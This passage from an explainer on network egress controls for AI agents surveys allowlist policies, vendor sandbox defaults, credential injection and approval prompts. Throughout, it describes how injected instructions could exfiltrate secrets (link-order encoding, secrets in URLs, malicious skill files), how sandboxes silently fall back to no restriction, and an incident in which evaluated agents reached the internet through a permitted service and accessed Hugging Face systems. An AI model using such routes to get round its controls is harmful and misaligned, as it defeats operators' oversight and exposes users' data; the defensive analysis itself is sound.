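`search_web@results . fetch_page(url=PREDICATE(in_results))*`

The agent first searches, and Sapien saves the output as `results`. The agent may then fetch any number of pages, as long as a small function, here called `in_results`, finds each address in `results`. This policy would permit all twelve of Tuesday's sites without anyone having listed them. It would also refuse a made-up address that an injected instruction supplied to carry a secret.

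However, the policy would block a useful link on one of those pages. If it permitted such links too, an attacker could publish a page with one link for each letter of the alphabet, and a hijacked agent could spell out a password by opening the links in the right order. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can leak information through the order of permitted calls.

In the tests, the policy writer often chose a simpler policy that left reading tools unrestricted when the request did not specify what to read. These policies permit one AgentDojo attack that only tries to make the agent visit an address the attacker has chosen. Unrestricted reading accounted for 16.1% of the attacks that remained possible on that benchmark.

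### Asking, reading only, or widening the policy

An operator could ask the user about each new site. With Progent, the model could add all twelve sites in one update after the search, so the user would get only one question, but it would cover twelve unfamiliar names. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), one vendor reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but the figure is consistent with NVIDIA's warning about people who approve requests without reading them.

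MiniScope, a 2025 system, is designed to reduce the access an agent requests. It works with OAuth scopes, the named permissions through which users give a program limited access to their online accounts. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope ranks scopes by which ones contain others, then uses a cost model to choose a minimal set for the user to approve. Suppose a task needs either read access to all of a user's calendars or full access to one. Neither permission contains the other, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which to request. MiniScope could help an assistant that works across several accounts, but it does little for research on public websites, which have no scopes to rank.

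Letting the agent read but not send suits the library question better, because the user only wants an answer. For browser agents, Christodorescu and colleagues favour rules about the HTTP requests that clicks produce, since clicks alone don't reliably separate reading from posting. A request to read a page can still carry a secret in its address. The policy could reduce that risk by also limiting what the agent reads on the user's own systems. The library question requires no passwords or customer records, and an agent that never reads them can't leak them to any of the twelve sites.

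Widening the policy only when the agent gets stuck would also avoid many false blocks. In *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a limited set of information and tools for each type of task, and full access only if their first attempt failed a self-check. In simulated liquid cooling, this raised accuracy to 0.715, from 0.652 with full access from the start, but in power grids full access remained the most accurate. This suggests that starting with less access need not hurt performance, but the experiment did not test security. An attacker who could make the self-check fail would get the agent full access.

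Agents also tend to use more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. An agent's request for a wider policy is therefore weak evidence that the task requires one.

The conflict is hardest to avoid when a task needs both private data and the open web. Suppose a user asks why the company's server keeps crashing. The agent has to read internal logs and search the web for the error messages, which sends part of a log outside the company. Showing the user the exact query and asking for approval may work best here. The user can probably judge whether an error message reveals anything confidential, even if they have never heard of the sites that the search will return.

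## What deployed products do, and what has happened

Vendors of coding agents mostly ship either a list of destinations or no restriction, and let the customer change that default. They rarely write permissions for each task. At least one product can also propose a list from observed traffic, as MUDgee did for household devices.

### A list proposed from open connections

Cisco's DefenseClaw, security software for agents, includes a helper that looks at an agent's current connections and drafts a firewall configuration. Cisco's *Egress observer* describes what the helper does:

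1. It runs `lsof`, a standard Unix program that lists open files and connections, and keeps the established outbound TCP connections that use IPv4. It drops those to private or local addresses.
2. It tries to find a name for each remote address through a reverse DNS lookup.
3. It searches the source files of the agent's skills for web addresses and extracts the domains.
4. It adds the observed domains and addresses to a set of defaults, and writes a default-deny configuration from the result.
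5. It reports any observed connections that this configuration would block.

Searching the skill files can find destinations the agent hasn't contacted yet, as AutoMUD did with source code. But the search only finds addresses written out in full, so it misses those the model picks up from a web page. It may also find addresses that appear only in comments, and the author of a malicious skill could get their own server onto the proposed list by mentioning it in the files.

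The larger problem is that `lsof` shows only the connections that are open when it runs. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent connects to each of its twelve sites for two seconds, at different times, and the operator runs the observer once a minute. The observer then has a 1-in-30 chance of seeing each site and a 67% chance of missing all twelve. It may miss fewer in practice because clients often keep connections open for reuse. It is most likely to see the connection to the model provider, which the operator already knew about.

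A snapshot of IPv4 TCP connections also leaves out IPv6, anything sent over UDP (including most DNS lookups and HTTP/3), and failed connections, even those the agent needed. The reverse lookup is unreliable too, because it returns whatever name the address's owner has registered. On a cloud platform, that is often the provider's label for a machine rather than the site the agent requested. MUDgee avoided this problem by saving the device's own DNS lookups. If the observer finds no name, the proposal may contain a bare IP address, which stops working when the site moves to a new address.

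The report of connections that the list would block is a weak test for false blocks, because the observer builds the configuration from the same connections it then checks, so few of them should fail. An empty report is therefore little evidence that the list will allow the connections the next task needs. Cisco also provides a stored record of outbound requests, separate from the observer, which an operator could use to test last week's proposed configuration on this week's connections.

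### Switching from logging to enforcement

No team seems to have published a first-hand account of enforcing an allow-list learned from an agent's traffic, with figures for what the list blocked. Vendors have published advice. *How to add outbound allow-listing and egress control to an agent sandbox*, from the sandbox vendor Blaxel, recommends logging traffic under realistic tasks in a staging environment, a test copy of the production system. The operator then separates the connections the sandbox needs to function, such as package installations, from those the agent's tools make. The first group changes rarely, so the infrastructure team can keep it locked, while the agent's developers can edit the second group themselves.

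According to Blaxel, the most common failure occurs when developers add an integration but nobody adds its domain to the allowlist. The feature works in staging, where the restrictions are loose, and breaks in production. Blaxel warns that an agent that calls three services in development often calls dozens on real tasks, though it gives no data for this. It concedes that a fixed list would break a research agent, and suggests a proxy that authorises each request instead.

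Changes to the software around an agent can make a list out of date too. CodeRabbit, the maker of a code-review tool, tells customers with a restricted Claude Code cloud environment to switch to a custom list and add CodeRabbit's domains to the defaults. The default list of OpenShell, the sandbox that Singh and Srinivasa tested, fits Claude Code, but NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* warns that if a customer runs OpenAI's Codex under it, the proxy will refuse even the agent's calls to its own model.

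### GitLab's four permanent destinations

GitLab, the code-hosting company, starts from a much shorter list. Its remote agents run as jobs on a build server. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* lists four destinations that a sandboxed agent can always reach and that nobody can remove: the local machine, the computer that hosts the container, the customer's GitLab site and the service that runs GitLab's agents. Monday's bug fix would need at least the package registry added, unless the container already held the project's dependencies.

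A GitLab project can add domains in a configuration file in its repository. It can also switch on a recommended list of more than 100 domains for package registries and development tools. GitLab leaves this list off by default and warns that an agent could use the domains on it to send data out.

Administrators can add up to 500 permitted domains and 500 blocked domains of their own, and decide whether projects may add more permitted domains. Projects can add blocked domains either way. Progent similarly requires approval to widen a policy but not to narrow it.

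The sandbox relies on Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, an open-source program that has to be installed in the container and needs certain operating-system privileges. If it can't start, the agent runs without it and can reach anything the build machine can. The job log shows a warning. An administrator can make the job fail instead, but this doesn't guarantee a working sandbox, because a project that supplies its own container also supplies the sandbox program, and GitLab checks only that a command with the right name is there. GitLab therefore recommends also limiting traffic with a firewall outside the job.

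If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code on a user's own machine runs commands without it, unless a setting that prevents this is turned on. This fallback lets the agent keep working, but it makes false blocks harder to count. An operator who sees no refusals for a month may conclude that the access list suits the agent's work when no list was in force.

### What other coding agents permit by default

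Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* and Cursor's *Security & Network* describe very different default settings for network access. The table also includes GitHub's Copilot, GitLab's agents and Claude Code on the user's machine.

| Product | Network access by default | Traffic outside the main control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local | no network limit on shell commands, because the sandbox is off | web tools and MCP servers, even with the sandbox on |
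| Claude Code, cloud | a list of package registries, code hosts and cloud platforms | connectors to other services, GitHub operations |
| Codex, cloud | none once the agent starts work | setup scripts, which have full access |
| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list | MCP servers, setup steps |
| Cursor cloud agents | the whole internet | Cursor's services and code hosts, which every mode permits |
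| GitLab remote agents | four destinations | everything, if the sandbox can't start |

Cursor gives its cloud agents open network access by default and lets them run all terminal commands without approval, though it acknowledges that an injected instruction could make an agent upload code to a malicious site. OpenAI gives Codex no network access unless the customer turns it on. The customer can then restrict the agent to a preset list of about 70 domains and to HTTP methods that normally only read data. The products do similar work, so the companies seem to weigh interrupted tasks and leaked code differently. Neither company gives figures for how often its default interrupts tasks or leaks code.

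The preset lists mostly cover the same registries but differ on cloud storage. The list for Claude Code in the cloud includes `*.amazonaws.com`. In Davidovich and colleagues' experiment, a 205-entry version of that list lowered agents' task success by about two percentage points at most. GitLab's recommended list has narrower Amazon entries, but one of them, `*.s3.amazonaws.com`, still covers anyone's storage buckets. OpenAI's list has no Amazon entry. Cursor stores its agents' screenshots and logs on Amazon, and tells customers to permit only the exact host, not a wildcard for the whole region's storage.

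Who can widen the list also matters. In Cursor, a user's own setting overrides the team's unless an administrator on the enterprise plan locks it. For Copilot, repository administrators can add entries unless the organisation prohibits it. Claude Code's cloud environments have no organisation-wide list. Docker's hosted sandboxes permit a destination if any applicable policy allows it and none denies it. A policy called "Open" applies by default. If it permits everything, as its name suggests, adding a narrow allowlist won't restrict the agent until somebody turns "Open" off.

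### Learning the list from refusals

Some products help the operator build an allowlist from blocked requests instead of a log of permitted ones. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. GitLab's *Configurable network isolation and user notifications for Duo Agent platform* sets out a plan to record blocked connections so that users can review them and adjust their settings.

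A person sees each candidate address before it is allowed, which a list compiled automatically from a log doesn't ensure. The command also helps that person decide. A refused address next to `npm install` probably belongs to a dependency, but the same address in a command that uploads a file needs a closer look.

The warnings appear only after a block has interrupted the task, and they identify missing entries but not unneeded ones. GitHub lets an operator limit an entry to addresses below a certain path on a host. Its separate firewall for automated workflows makes broad entries easier. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, the single word `python` there permits a bundle of domains and their subdomains.

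### Tools that the list doesn't cover

A network list that looks strict can still miss most of what an agent does. Copilot's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, and GitHub says that it isn't a comprehensive security solution and that sophisticated attacks may get around it. Claude Code's sandbox has a similar limit, because Anthropic applies the list of permitted domains to shell commands and uses separate permission rules for fetching web pages. An agent could do all of Tuesday's research with the fetching tool, and the sandbox's list would not apply.

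In the cloud version of Claude Code, connectors also link the agent to services such as a ticket system. Their traffic passes through Anthropic's servers, so they work even if the customer has not permitted the service's host. To cut off a connected service, the customer has to remove the connector. The setting that blocks all network access also leaves the connection to Anthropic's model open, since the agent can't run without it.

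A broad permission for one control can also weaken another. Claude Code normally needs the user's approval to retry a command outside its local sandbox, but according to Anthropic, an existing rule that allows the command also allows the retry. A user who has allowed all uses of `curl`, a common tool for downloading and uploading files, has therefore also allowed it to run with no network restriction.

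General-purpose agents had even less protection in May 2026, when Pirch and colleagues compared four open-source ones, each the most popular of its type on GitHub. OpenClaw, by far the best known of the four with more than 360,000 GitHub stars, had no network filtering, and neither did Nanobot. IronClaw had partial filtering, which limited some tools to a list of addresses but did not cover tools that ran through MCP servers. Only NemoClaw, which puts a whole agent inside a sandbox, had full filtering.

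These projects change quickly, so the comparison may already be out of date. It also left out coding agents, where filtering seems to be more common. Pirch and colleagues' main recommendation, which applies to coding agents too, is that the same controls should cover browsing, email, messaging, shell commands and skills, because an attacker who finds one route restricted will use another.

### Opening the network and closing it again

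Codex has full internet access while its setup scripts run and, by default, none afterwards. This suits coding tasks where everything the agent needs can be downloaded before it starts work. The agent is then offline when it reads an issue or a file that might contain injected instructions. But if it needs another package partway through the task, the installation fails.

Cloudflare lets an operator change the rules at any point in a run. Its *outbound handlers* are small programs that run outside the sandbox and receive the agent's web requests. A handler can forward a request, change it or refuse it. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* gives an example with three steps:

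1. The operator's program applies a handler that permits only `github.com` and `npmjs.org`.
2. It installs the project's dependencies.
3. It replaces the handler with one that answers every request with a 403 error.

The sandbox doesn't have to restart between these steps. The operator's program issues the commands that change the handler, so an agent inside the sandbox can't simply reopen the network.

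The example also shows how easily a short list causes a false block. The handler accepts only host names that exactly match an entry on the list, and npm normally downloads packages from `registry.npmjs.org`, which isn't listed. As written, the first rule would probably refuse the installation it was meant to permit.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) argues that this keeps the network open for as little time as possible. That is true of installation, but packages can run code while they install, so the open period still carries some risk. Allowing two hosts during setup, as Cloudflare's example does, limits that risk more than Codex's full access does.

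Staged access depends on knowing when the agent will stop needing the network. This is possible for a bug fix, but in a research task the agent keeps opening pages until it writes its answer. For some mixed tasks, an operator could let the agent finish its web research, close the network, and then give it the private files. This wouldn't help with a crashing server, because the agent has to read the private logs before it knows what to search for.

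### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An agent often needs to act under the user's account, for example to push a patch. The simplest method is to put a password or token in the sandbox, where any script can read it and a hijacked agent can send it elsewhere. Cloudflare also considers short-lived tokens tied to a workload's identity. These expire soon after a task, but many services don't accept them.

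*Credential injection* keeps usable tokens out of the agent's hands. The agent sends an ordinary request to, say, a private code host, and the handler intercepts it, adds the token and passes it on. The handler can look up a different token for each sandbox, so two users' agents never share one. To let the handler read encrypted requests, Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps the private key outside it.

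If the proxy adds the token to every request, the agent can still do whatever the token allows. A hijacked agent might push malicious code or read other projects. It could also put a secret into a request to a permitted service, as Singh and Srinivasa's agent did.

Anthropic reduces this risk by combining credential injection with limits on how the credentials can be used. In the cloud version of Claude Code, a separate proxy adds the user's real GitHub credentials to requests. It accepts pushes only to the session's current branch and restricts GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to the session. A domain rule for `github.com` could not enforce either limit. Anthropic had to write a proxy specifically for GitHub to do this, and every other service would need its own.

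Other credentials don't get the same protection there. Anthropic has no dedicated store for secrets in these environments and advises against putting keys in the environment settings, where any command the agent runs can read them.

### How long an approval lasts

When no rule covers a request, many products ask the user. NVIDIA's red team recommends asking again each time an agent tries to make a connection that the sandbox would otherwise block, and says that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." A user who permits a file-sharing site so that the agent can download one document has not considered whether the agent may later upload something there. If that permission also covers uploads, an injected instruction can exploit it.

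Claude Code asks for permission the first time a command needs a new domain, which is close to what NVIDIA's team advises against. Asking every time would be safer only if people kept reading the requests. If Tuesday's agent makes five connections to each of its twelve sites, the user would get 60 requests instead of 12, which is already a lot. Pirch and colleagues warn that a malicious skill could exploit the resulting fatigue, and note that mobile phones have had the same problem with app permissions.

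NVIDIA's approach is to limit how often the user is asked for approval. A narrow allowlist permits the expected traffic, a company-wide denylist blocks certain destinations regardless of what the user says, and the user is asked only about the rest. This should work well for an agent that fixes bugs, but a research agent would still have to ask about almost every destination.

An approval can also last for one task. Superconductor's *Network sandboxing* describes a product that tells the user when it has blocked a domain and offers to keep blocking it, allow it for the current ticket, or allow it for the whole project. Allowing a domain for one ticket requires fewer approvals than NVIDIA's rule and doesn't add the domain to a permanent list. But it permits every later connection to that domain while the agent works on the ticket, including uploads.

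Claude Code's auto mode has another model answer some of the questions that would otherwise go to the user. The agent names the hosts that a command needs, and a classifier reviews them together with the command. The classifier isn't subject to fatigue as a human reviewer is, but it may make mistakes, and the agent whose request it reviews may already be following an attacker's instructions.

### What a permitted service can reach

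InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under internal evaluation reached the internet through a service their sandbox permitted, then gained access to systems at Hugging Face. The article draws on GitLab's analysis of the incident, which concludes that an allowlist is not a trust boundary, since an agent can attack or use any service on the list.

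An allowlist limits the agent's direct connections, but the agent can also reach whatever the permitted services will contact, fetch or pass on for it. A list with a single entry can therefore give access to a large part of the internet if that service retrieves pages on request. A search provider does this by design. Other services may do it only because of a flaw or a careless setting, and the operator may not know. One of GitLab's four permanent destinations is the computer that hosts the container, which gives the agent access to whatever other services run on it.

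With a learned list, this extra reach is especially likely to go unnoticed. The log may record that an agent contacted an internal service 500 times and downloaded a file each time, but it can't show what the service would do with a different kind of request, because no earlier task made one. More logging wouldn't help, since ordinary work may never use the route that an attacker or a determined agent would take.

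Someone therefore has to check what each listed service can reach, what it stores and who else can read it. That is manageable for GitLab's four destinations, but much less so for a preset list of more than 100, many of which belong to outside companies whose systems the operator can't inspect. InfoQ recommends that sensitive internal services check every caller's identity and permissions, instead of trusting a request because it comes from the development network. Shortening the list also helps, because removing a service closes the route through it to other systems.

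InfoQ also recommends monitoring agents' behavior, for example for repeated failures followed by a different approach. This signal would be noisy, because the agents in Davidovich and colleagues' experiment retried blocked hosts and then looked for substitutes during ordinary work. An alarm would have to distinguish an agent looking for another package mirror from one trying to bypass the access controls, and both can start with the same refused request.

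Some attacks don't use the agent's network connection. InfoQ describes several attacks on coding agents in which the agent changed a file or setting that a trusted program outside the sandbox later used. That program acted with its own, greater permissions, so even an empty allowlist might not have prevented the harm.
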